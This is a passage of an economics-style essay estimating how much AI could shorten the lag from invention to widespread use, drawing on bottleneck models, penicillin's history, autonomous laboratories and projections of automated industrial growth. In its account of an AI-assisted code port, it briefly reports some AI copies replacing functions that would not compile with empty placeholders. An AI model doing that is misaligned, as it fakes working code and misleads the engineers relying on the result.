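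Realistic speed-up factors are hard to choose because each depends on the mix of delays within the stage. Suppose the 10 years of development consist of ten rounds, each with six months of design and then six months of testing, and the testing time is fixed. AI that designs ten times faster cuts each round from 12 months to 6.6, so development takes 5.5 years, which is less than twice as fast. To come close to a fivefold speed-up, AI would also have to learn more from each test. If it needed only four rounds, development would take 2.2 years. Better thinking can therefore reduce the total fixed time by reducing the number of tests, even if each test takes as long as before.

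### When stages overlap

Real projects rarely finish one stage before they start the next. A firm may build its factory while a regulator is still examining the product. When two stages start together and both have to finish before the project can continue, the longer one determines the delay.

In the example, running manufacturing (5 years) alongside regulation (4 years) cuts the original total from 40 years to 36. Shortening manufacturing from 5 years to 2 would then save only 1 year, rather than the 3 it would save if the stages ran in sequence, because regulation would still take 4 years.

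Complementary investment and diffusion can also overlap, since some firms reorganise while others are still hearing about the technology. If they run side by side, the original total falls to 28 years, or 8.5 with all the improvements from the table, so AI still speeds up the process only about 3.3 times. The maximum speedup possible without faster regulation drops from tenfold to sevenfold, because the other stages added less time to begin with. If past stages overlapped a good deal, adding up their separate durations exaggerates how much time AI could save.

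AI might also lead firms to overlap stages they used to run in sequence. A company that builds a factory before it has permission to sell loses its investment if the regulator refuses. If AI could predict the decision well, more companies might take that risk. Going from 40 years in sequence to 8.5 years with overlaps is a 4.7-fold speed-up, but part of that comes from spending money earlier rather than from completing any stage faster.

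### Queues

The stage formula describes a single project in isolation, but many projects share the same test laboratories, factories and regulators. A surge of discoveries can overwhelm these shared resources.

In another invented example, a testing centre handles 50 projects a year and used to receive 50, so none had to wait. Then AI quadruples the rate of discovery, and the centre receives 200 a year. It still handles only 50, so its backlog grows by 150 a year. If the centre takes projects in order of arrival, one that arrives after a year has 150 ahead of it and waits three years, while one that arrives after five years has 750 ahead of it and waits fifteen.

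A queue like this in the middle of the chain can cancel the gain from faster invention. In the 40-year example, AI saved 4.5 years by making invention ten times faster. Any project that reached the testing centre more than a year and a half after the surge began would wait more than 4.5 years there, so faster discovery would have lengthened its overall lag.

Something similar could happen with new materials. In the talk *AI in Research & Development* at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) described GNoME, an AI tool from Google DeepMind that predicts which materials are stable. It proposed about ten times as many stable materials as researchers had known before, but someone still has to find out which of them are useful.

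But a longer average lag need not mean slower progress. The testing centre in the example still completes 50 projects a year. If its staff can pick the most promising 50 out of 200, the public gets better products than before, while weaker projects wait indefinitely. Many of those may address problems that better projects have already solved. The queue does the most harm when nobody can tell in advance which projects are good, as is often true of drugs. If AI also quadruples the centre's capacity, no queue forms.

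### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The stage formula also leaves out what happens to the money and people that automation frees. If machines take over data analysis, a laboratory can hire more people to run experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that takes account of this. He divides research into many tasks and assumes that a laboratory with a fixed budget spends it to best effect. At any given moment:

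rate of progress = constant × [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Here r(j) is the output of task j, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The expression is an average whose type depends on θ. With θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, in which a surplus of one task makes up for a shortage of another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the task with the lowest output counts.

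If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and AI makes one of them infinitely productive, the ordinary average of their outputs becomes infinite, while the harmonic mean rises only to 2. The stage formula is also a harmonic mean, with each stage's speed-up factor weighted by that stage's share of the original time. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole system runs when only some of its parts improve.

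Jones then calculates how far AI could accelerate progress in a field. Let s be the share of research spending that goes on things other than labour, about one-third according to official statistics, and let ρ be the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, and θ = −1, the greatest possible acceleration is:

1 / [ρ(1 − s)]²

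| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| A quarter | 4 times |
| Half | 9 times |
| Three-quarters | 36 times |
| Nine-tenths | 225 times |

In the top row, research only slightly more than doubles in speed, even though every existing machine has become infinitely good at its job. Even that is a generous estimate, because the non-labour third of spending includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI could perform only half of these non-labour tasks, research would speed up by a factor of 1.44.

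The lower rows are much more favourable to AI. Taking over more human tasks matters far more than doing a few of them very well. Jones counts AI as transformative in a field if it makes progress ten times faster, and with θ = −1 this requires it to take over roughly half of the human research tasks or more. He applies this test to Amodei's millions of geniuses. However clever they are, they cannot make progress ten times faster if people still have to do more than half of the tasks.

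Amodei also predicts a tenfold acceleration in biology. He expects AI to perform or direct nearly everything that biologists do, by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to run. In Jones's terms, an experiment that a robot carries out is an automated task, but one that a technician carries out on an AI's instructions is still partly a human task. Whether a tenfold acceleration is possible therefore depends a good deal on how quickly robots take over physical laboratory work. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest gains in drug development.

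Jones's figures are too high for research that consists largely of waiting. Making one-third of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.5 under the stage formula. Jones gets 2.25 because in his calculation the laboratory also puts the money it saves into the remaining tasks, which speeds up the work by another factor of 1.5. But spending more doesn't make a mouse age faster. The laboratory can buy more mice, but that helps only if it can then run fewer experiments in sequence.

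The model may understate the gains in other respects. It holds the research budget fixed, but a tenfold improvement in what a laboratory gets for its money would probably attract more funding. However, the multiples describe the initial acceleration, and he expects the long-run effect on economic growth to be smaller because ideas become harder to find.

The results also depend heavily on θ. Jones takes his central value from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they estimated θ from differences between people on research teams. How much a weak colleague holds back a strong one is at best indirect evidence of how much slow experiments would hold back a superb AI analyst.

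In the San Francisco talk, Jones gave a more intuitive argument. Over the past fifty years, the number of calculations a computer can do per dollar has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while by his figures the economy's productivity has only tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet nobody thinks economics now advances millions of times faster. This is good evidence that huge gains on a narrow set of tasks do not transform a field, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over most of the tasks.

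Agrawal and colleagues describe research with weaker bottlenecks. They divide it into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them, and they multiply the productivity of these four stages to get overall productivity. A tenfold improvement in any one stage therefore raises overall productivity tenfold, even if the others, such as testing, don't improve. But they intend the formula loosely and warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the whole process for a long time, so they too seem to doubt that better hypotheses can make up for a lack of testing.

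### The dispute over whether slow tasks bind

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Matt Clancy takes the strictest view of bottlenecks. He explains a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which innovation consists of a huge number of tasks, none of which can be skipped. His simplified version measures technology in steps, each of which takes twice as much inventive work as the one before.

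If people do all the work and their number grows by 0.7% a year, the workforce doubles every century, so society climbs one step per century. If machines also take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, the people they replace move to the tasks that are left. The number of people on each remaining task then grows by 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years, so society climbs a step every 23 years. That pace is the same whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, because people always have to finish their part.

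With full automation, progress could keep accelerating. If each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots and the next step needs only twice as much work, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. A step that took a century would be followed by steps of twenty years, four years and less than one year. Clancy suspects that the last few per cent of tasks will be unusually hard to automate, so that full automation always seems close but never quite arrives. He says he would be wrong if scientists could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, because AI would then not need to do the experiments, and progress could accelerate without full automation.

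In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Tamay Besiroglu accepts that bottlenecks exist but thinks they are too weak to prevent explosive growth. He estimates that if AI automated three-quarters of all tasks, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to get the same benefit as from doubling every human input. But he expects their number to grow at least that much. He argues that even if AI could never do the remaining quarter, output might rise ten- or a hundredfold. Investors would also focus on automating whatever was still slow, because that would be the most profitable.

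Clancy replies that investors have always had this incentive. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who did calculations by hand, and spending on research rose, yet American growth stayed at around 2% a year. Besiroglu thinks this history is a poor guide to AI because AI could take over many tasks at once.

Under Benjamin Jones's formula, if AI takes over three-quarters of human research tasks, the greatest possible acceleration is 36 times with θ = −1, but only 6 times if no task can make up for any other. The comparison with Besiroglu is rough, because the formula is about research and he was describing the whole economy, but 36 is well within his range. Jones uses the model to urge caution, yet it supports Besiroglu if AI can do most of the work and the estimate of θ = −1 is right. The gap between 6 and 36 comes entirely from how strictly the tasks depend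 on one another, which nobody has measured for AI.

Slow progress in some industries also holds back the economy as a whole, because fast progress in others does not make up for it. Clancy expects the products of industries that AI transforms to become so cheap that those industries hardly count in total output, as happened to farming. Agrawal and colleagues report similar conclusions from the growth economist Charles Jones. In his model with Christopher Tonetti, automation leaves output only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above after 40. Jones also calculates that automating all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50% even if the machines were infinitely productive.

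But the delay between discovery and impact could shrink a lot even if total output grows slowly. A new battery could reach most drivers in 12 years instead of 40 without the tenfold rise in growth that Clancy and Besiroglu were debating. Even in Clancy's model, a sudden jump in the number of automated tasks produces a burst of faster progress. So even if his argument against explosive growth is correct, it does not show that new technologies will keep taking decades to spread.

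Clancy's examples of processes that take a fixed time are a more serious problem for the reply. In his model, automation speeds up the remaining tasks because displaced workers move to them, but extra workers can't make a disease progress faster. Besiroglu's answer is to run experiments in parallel, and his example is rockets. At present a company may launch one, watch it explode, redesign it and launch the next a year later. A much richer economy could launch tens or hundreds of different designs almost at once. This would be wasteful, but he thinks enough simultaneous tests can often provide as much information as a sequence.

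That seems plausible where engineers can list the likely designs in advance. Parallel testing works less well when the first test reveals a problem nobody had imagined, because the next design has to wait for that result. A hundred simultaneous drug trials would also need roughly a hundred times as many patients as one, and a shortage of volunteers would create the kind of queue described above. Parallel testing could therefore remove a lot of fixed time from rocketry but much less from medicine.

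On consent, Besiroglu argues that AI could be so valuable that governments would face enormous pressure to remove legal obstacles. Clancy points out that this assumes AI is already very powerful. If the obstacles keep people from seeing what AI can do, that pressure may never build. It would have to come first from uses that are already legal, such as writing software, or from countries with looser rules.

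## Invention, development and scale-up

In the illustrative 40-year timeline, development and scale-up took ten years, longer than any other stage. Engineers spend most of those years repeatedly designing a version, building a prototype, testing it until something fails, working out why, and changing the design. When the prototype works at one size, they build a larger one, which usually fails in new ways. How much AI can shorten this stage depends on how much of the time engineers spend thinking and how much they spend waiting for tests to finish.

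### From a result to a working product

A chemist can report a new battery material after a carefully run reaction has worked a few times, but a manufacturer needs that reaction to work every day, with ordinary raw materials, for operators who did not invent it, and cheaply enough to sell the material at a price customers will pay.

Engineers therefore start by setting targets for cost, purity and lifetime. They choose equipment, calculate how much heat and material will flow through it, and build a pilot plant that makes kilograms where the chemist made grams. They deliberately run it under bad conditions, such as with an impure ingredient or a failed pump, because a failure there costs far less than one in a full-sized factory. Fixing one fault often causes another. For example, a solvent that dissolves the product better may be harder to remove.

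*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) says that materials usually take 10 to 20 years to go from laboratory discovery to commercial product, and suggests that automated laboratories could collapse this timeline. But the gains it cites, such as shortening experimental cycles from months to days, are in laboratory work, and much of the 10 to 20 years comes after that stage.

### Why a process that works in a flask can fail in a plant

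Many reactions give off heat, which escapes mainly through the walls of the vessel. As a vessel gets larger, the heat produced grows faster than the wall area. A 1,000-litre tank produces a thousand times as much heat as a one-litre flask of the same shape, but has only a hundred times as much wall. A reaction that stays lukewarm in the flask may therefore get hot enough in the tank to spoil the product. It may even run away, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter and so release heat faster. Engineers can add cooling coils or feed in one ingredient slowly, but slow feeding makes every batch take longer.

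Mixing also gets harder at larger scale. In stirred tanks of the same shape with turbulent flow, the time needed to blend the contents depends mainly on how fast the stirrer turns. The power needed per litre is roughly proportional to N³L², where N is the stirrer's speed and L is the tank's width. Blending the 1,000-litre tank as quickly as the flask requires the same N, but the tank is about ten times as wide, so each litre needs about a hundred times as much power. Few factories can afford this, and stirring that hard can damage living cells. Large tanks therefore mix slowly, and an ingredient added at the top stays concentrated there long enough to cause unwanted reactions.

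Impurities are less predictable. Industrial ingredients contain traces of substances that laboratory-grade ones do not. Factories also reuse solvents to save money, so a by-product too scarce to notice in one batch can build up across a hundred batches. In 1998, two years after launching its HIV drug ritonavir, Abbott Laboratories had to withdraw the capsules because a less soluble crystal form that nobody had seen before had appeared in production.

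The shape of a small container can affect how well a process works. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tested mixtures that make a protein without living cells. One recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the wells of a plastic plate, although both held 20 microlitres. The researchers suspect that the tubes let in more oxygen. Of the six top recipes listed, this one tied for the highest yield in tubes but had the lowest in the 384-well plates used for screening.

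Simulation can deal with much of the heat and mixing problem, because physicists know the equations and engineers already solve them for new equipment. AI could set up far more of these simulations and compare thousands of tank designs before anyone builds one. But the simulations require the rate of every reaction, including the unwanted ones, and someone has to measure those rates. They also leave out any impurity that nobody thought to include. Programs that predict crystal structures can suggest forms to look for, but they do not reliably predict which will appear in a factory. Living cells are even harder to simulate, because they change their behaviour when food or oxygen runs short. AI should therefore save more pilot runs on a heat exchanger than on a fermentation tank.

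### Penicillin: years of neglect and years of work

Penicillin went through all of these steps, and its history is documented well enough to separate the periods when people were working on it from those when they were not.

| Period | What happened | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 to 1939 | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. A few small groups tried to purify it and gave up. | Neglect, and an unsolved problem of extraction |
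| 1939 to 1941 | Howard Florey's team in Oxford purified it, cured infected mice and treated the first patients. | Skilled work with little money and equipment |
| 1941 to 1944 | American and British laboratories and firms learned to produce it in bulk. | Scale-up |

Lack of attention was the main cause of the delay in developing penicillin, but not the only one. Fleming's 1929 paper presented penicillin largely as an aid to growing certain bacteria in the laboratory. His assistants tried to purify it, and the biochemist Harold Raistrick and his colleagues tried again a few years later, but it broke down easily and they lost it during extraction. Many doctors also doubted that any drug could cure a bacterial infection inside the body, until the first sulfa drugs did so in the mid-1930s.

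In Oxford, Norman Heatley found a way to extract penicillin by moving it between solvents and water of different acidity. In May 1940 the team infected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. The untreated four were dead by the next morning. But because the mould needed air, it grew only on the surface of a liquid, and the researchers had to use hundreds of shallow vessels, including bedpans. Their first patient with a serious infection, a policeman, began to recover in February 1941 but died after the penicillin ran out.

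Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States in July 1941. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould produced much more penicillin in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. Its staff also looked for better moulds and found one on a cantaloupe from a local market. The remaining problem was to grow the mould throughout a deep tank, which meant blowing sterile air through thousands of gallons of liquid and stirring it without letting in other microbes. Pfizer, which already made other chemicals by fermentation, opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944. American output rose roughly 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

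Scale-up took less than three years, which is very fast. Money helped mainly by letting people try several things at once. Some researchers improved the liquid while others looked for better moulds and engineers tested tanks. Other firms kept making penicillin in bottles and trays, so doctors had some supply while the tanks were being developed. The British and American governments also backed an attempt to make penicillin chemically, in case fermentation failed. About a thousand chemists worked on it, but they found no practical method during the war, and John Sheehan completed the first full synthesis only in 1957. A great deal of skilled labour did not solve this problem quickly, though the failure did not delay the tanks.

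About fifteen and a half years passed between the discovery of penicillin and the Brooklyn plant, but only about five of them were years of sustained work. If researchers had begun that work immediately and carried it out at the same pace, the lag would have been about a third as long. Abundant AI labour could plausibly bring this about by following up many of the odd results that busy people set aside. It could not be relied on to recognise in 1929 that penicillin was the result that mattered, so it would have had to pursue many other leads, most of them worthless, and persist with penicillin after the first extractions failed.

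Developing penicillin also required unusually little fixed time. The mould grows in days, and patients improve within days, so each round of testing was short. A drug that slows dementia would need much larger trials than doctors ran in 1941, and years of observation even with the same money and urgency.

### Porting half a million lines of code

Software development doesn't depend on physical processes such as growing mould or cooling tanks, so it should be close to the upper limit of what AI can do for development. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, was written in a language called Zig, and frequent memory errors made it crash or leak memory. Rust, another language, detects many such errors before the program runs. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that rewriting 535,496 lines in Rust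 would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

Sumner did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It cost about $165,000 at the company's public prices. He first spent three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, for instance, the copies kept undoing one another's work, and later some replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders.

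Finishing in 11 days instead of a year is a speed-up of about 33 times. However, the year is Sumner's guess, and he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The 11 days also exclude the work done after he merged the new code into the project, when the team did eleven rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new version on 17 June, about six weeks after the work started. Measured to that date, the speed-up would still be around eight times, even if a human team's version had needed no checking after the year of work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code was using the new version by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy.

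Two features of the project made it especially suitable for AI. The old program specified what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what to build. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language of the code, so each copy of Claude could find out within minutes whether its change worked. Few products have anything similar. For a new chemical plant, the nearest equivalent is a pilot plant, which takes months to build and can test only one set of conditions at a time.

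Sumner adds that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it could not pause bug fixes for a year. Realistically, it would have kept repairing the old version. As with penicillin, much of the gain came from making a neglected project worth starting, which a comparison of 11 days with one year leaves out.

### Agents that can build but choose badly

Developing something new also requires deciding which approach to try and when to abandon it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do this, using two unpublished AI research papers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference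 submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. People had to patch one software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

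The two agents began with ideas similar to the authors' own. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after getting poor results. One agent had planned to spend up to two days exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed to rethink the experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

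An agent that behaved like this in the early 1930s would probably have dropped penicillin when the first extractions failed, as the human researchers did. Working faster would not have helped, because the agent would have made the same wrong decision sooner.

The study covers two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all of the same faults. They plan to test newer models, which may not share this weakness. AI would by definition have to overcome it to reach the science-automation milestone, so the result is better evidence about when the milestone might arrive than about the lag afterwards. It also suggests that engineering that people can specify clearly may speed up well before research does.

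### Work at the laboratory bench

Physical work requires practical skill as well as instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the central sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Too few people finished for the difference to mean much.

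Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and tended to get further through the steps of every task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have raised it at all. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it shows what a technique looks like.

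This trial is weak evidence against fast development by AI, because the models are now more than a year old and experienced technicians would need less help than novices. But a model can know a procedure well and still guide a novice through it poorly, and the trial, unlike written tests of biological knowledge, can detect this.

Self-driving laboratories use robots, which avoids the problem of teaching people. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), such a laboratory records the knowledge gained so far, uses an algorithm to choose the next experiments, and carries them out with automated equipment. The algorithm then uses the results to make its next choice. Errors do more damage than in software, because a wrong command can break equipment or waste scarce materials.

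Smith and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describe one of the largest recent examples. GPT-5, a 2025 model, designed mixtures for making a test protein, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared and measured them. In six months they tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best published recipe.

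People still prepared, loaded and unloaded the chemicals. They bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, diluted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, changed others to reduce the solids that formed in them, and tested the best mixtures in tubes by hand. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every mixture. The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round, just after these improvements. By then GPT-5 had also gained access to the internet, better data and the paper describing the previous best recipe, so it is impossible to tell how much of the jump was due to the model. The comparison with a published recipe also cannot show how well human scientists would have done with the same robots.

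The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials, now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). People decide what to look for, maintain the machines and clear blockages, sometimes by logging in from home at night. They also have to check the results. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but they corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new. The number of reliable discoveries therefore doesn't necessarily rise as fast as the number of experiments.

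### Blekhman's case that experiments set the pace

The biologist Ran Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that current AI speeds up the wrong part of research. It quickly reads papers, suggests hypotheses and analyses data. But scientists spend most of a biomedical project waiting for cells to grow, mice to breed, volunteers to enrol, and funders and ethics committees to decide. He points out that if reading and thinking take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

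His arithmetic is right, but the 5% is an example, not a measurement. His calculation also assumes that faster thinking leaves the rest of the project unchanged. Suppose a project takes 100 months, with 5 spent on thinking, 60 on experiments and 35 on waiting for grants and approvals. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and also halves the number of experiments that must be run in sequence, about 65 months remain. If it cuts that number to a sixth, about 45 months remain, 35 of them spent waiting for grants and approvals.

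Researchers have begun to measure how many experiments good choices can save. They use two ratios:

- Acceleration factor = experiments that random choice needs to reach a target ÷ experiments that the algorithm needs
- Enhancement factor = best result the algorithm finds ÷ best result random choice finds, after the same number of experiments

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) finds an average acceleration factor of six across published studies, and a larger one when there are more ingredients or settings to vary. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports enhancement factors of 1.8 and 2 after 100 experiments.

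These results are encouraging, but chemists do not choose experiments at random, so an algorithm that needs a sixth as many experiments as random choice may be only slightly better than an experienced chemist. The algorithms also searched among options that people had already defined. Choosing what to search for is closer to the task that Kirgis's agents failed. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, the Substack writer cpwalker mentions a similar gap in Kosmos, an AI research system whose statements were 85% accurate for data analysis but only 57.9% accurate for interpretation.

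Running experiments in parallel also saves time, but this saving does not simply multiply with the saving from choosing experiments well. Suppose random choice would need 600 one-day experiments, and an algorithm that learns from each result needs only 100, which take 100 days one at a time. If the laboratory can run 50 at once, the algorithm has to choose the first 50 before seeing any results, so some will be wasted. It might need four batches (200 experiments) instead of two, which would still take only four days. Parallel work uses more materials to save time, so the price of materials can become the limit. OpenAI gives this as a reason for trying to make protein production cheaper, since automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions while a human team runs dozens.

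Much of the time people attribute to physical experiments is also not fixed. In the GPT-5 project, each mixture needed to react for about 20 hours. If the robots had room for every plate in a round at once, the reactions for all six rounds would have taken about five days, but the project took six months. Smith and colleagues do not break down the remaining time, but it must have included queues for the robots and the time people spent preparing and improving materials.

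Planning can also be slow. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, a scientist and an engineer can take weeks to turn an experiment into instructions for a robot. The laboratory has built an AI system to do this.

Blekhman's best example supports the same point. Capable, a company in San Francisco, announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that it did this mainly by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This is good evidence that faster drug design alone would have achieved little. It is also evidence that the old delay was largely organisational, because the animals' biology had not changed. Under full-chain automation, AI would do much of this reorganisation too, but 24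 hours of data can't show how a treatment affects a disease that develops over months.

A reader commenting on Blekhman's post suggests a way to test whether AI chooses better experiments. Scientists could test some of the AI's lower-ranked candidates along with its top-ranked ones, and see whether the top-ranked ones succeed more often. If they don't, the AI is only producing more suggestions for the same laboratories to test. The same reader points out that when scientists tested ideas from Robin, an AI system used to look for a treatment for a form of blindness, they replaced the cells it had proposed with others that were easier to obtain. So even when an AI proposes a good experiment, scientists may not be able to carry it out as planned.

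Blekhman is therefore right about AI that only speeds up thinking in today's laboratories, and he concedes with the "(yet)" in his title that this could change. His argument is much weaker against AI that also plans the work, runs the robots and reorganises the laboratory around them. How much weaker depends on how long each test takes. Chemists can test many catalysts in hours, so AI could go through years of normal development in weeks. A battery that has to last ten years is harder to test quickly. Engineers already speed up ageing by heating batteries and charging them more often, but they can trust this shortcut for a new chemistry only after comparing the results with batteries that have aged at the normal rate.

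## Manufacturing capacity and construction

Once engineers have a process that works at full scale, manufacturers have to build enough plants to meet demand. For one new type of battery, they can buy machines, steel and electricity that the economy already produces. If AI brought hundreds of new products to this point at once, their manufacturers would compete for the same supplies, and total capacity would have to grow. How fast it could grow depends on how quickly existing machines can make more machines.

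### Why machines and workers limit growth

A hypothetical economy has 100 identical machines. Some are in a steel mill, where each makes one tonne of steel a year. The rest are in a machine factory, where each turns one tonne of steel into one new machine a year. With 50 machines in each place, the economy makes 50 new machines a year and grows by 50%. No other split gives faster growth. With 20 in the mill and 80 in the factory, for example, there is only enough steel for 20 new machines, and most of the factory's machines are idle. If 10 machines wear out each year, the best possible growth falls to 40%.

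If an economy has only 100 people and each machine needs an operator, the machines' owners have no reason to build a 101st, because nobody could run it. They replace machines that wear out and use the rest of their capacity to make consumer goods. Rich countries behave similarly. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could operate the machines, factories could make the operators too, and only the machines would limit growth.

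### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, worked out how fast a fully automated version of American industry could grow. He assumes that AI can do any work a person can at a competitive cost, but that technology otherwise stays as it is. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Take the government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The latest detailed set covers 2017, and Binder uses 398 industries.
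2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs to produce a dollar of output a year, and the rate at which they wear out.
3. Replace every worker with robots and computing power, and count these as further things that the economy has to produce.
4. Find the mix of industries that grows fastest when the economy reinvests everything it makes.

The answer to the fourth step is the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies:

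x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. In the imaginary economy of mills and machine factories, g is 50% a year. Binder's rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g.

For physical work, Binder assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000. If it does work worth $30 an hour almost around the clock, it produces about $260,000 of labour a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Such robots now cost up to a few hundred thousand dollars, but they contain much the same materials as cars, and he expects mass production to make them far cheaper.

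He bases the cost of computing on an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. Because people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server could replace more than a hundred workers.

With plants running their present hours, the economy would double every 1.2 years. If robots and computing needed ten times as much capital, it would still double in 2.1 years. This is reassuring about robot prices but less so about computing. The estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain plausibly spans four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be a hundred times Binder's central figure.

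The result also holds outside the United States. For most of the 18 rich countries that Binder checked, free labour would allow growth rates between 0.39 a year (Germany) and 0.68 a year (France), which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 and 1.0 years.

### What makes the doubling time longer

Binder then removes some of the favourable assumptions. The table shows his results if plants operate day and night, with normal stops for maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

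| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

If plants kept their current operating hours, the value in the last row would be 0.23, which implies a doubling time of three years. The headline doubling time of about a year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests nearly everything. How much people would actually reinvest is a political and social matter that cannot be determined from input-output tables.

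Metals are a fairly minor constraint. Copper ore gets poorer as miners use up the best deposits, but mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger constraint, because building four times today's stock of capital would largely exhaust the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would severely damage the climate.

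Running everything on clean electricity would avoid both problems but slow growth. Including labour costs and assuming plants run day and night, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, using costs projected for 2030. These rates mean doubling times of about 17 and 18 months, before accounting for construction delays and consumption. The solar figure is probably too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of storage, so factories would need more batteries to run through the night or would produce less by stopping at sunset.

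### Why construction delays cost more when growth is fast

A factory's steel and concrete produce nothing until it is finished. Tying them up for two years loses little output when the economy grows by 3% a year, but if the economy doubles every year, the same materials could have gone into quicker projects and helped to produce four times as much by the time the factory opened.

Suppose that each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and that new capital takes L years to start work. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the growth rate g then satisfies:

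g = a × e^(−gL)

Solving this for a few values gives:

| Growth rate with no delay | With a six-month delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
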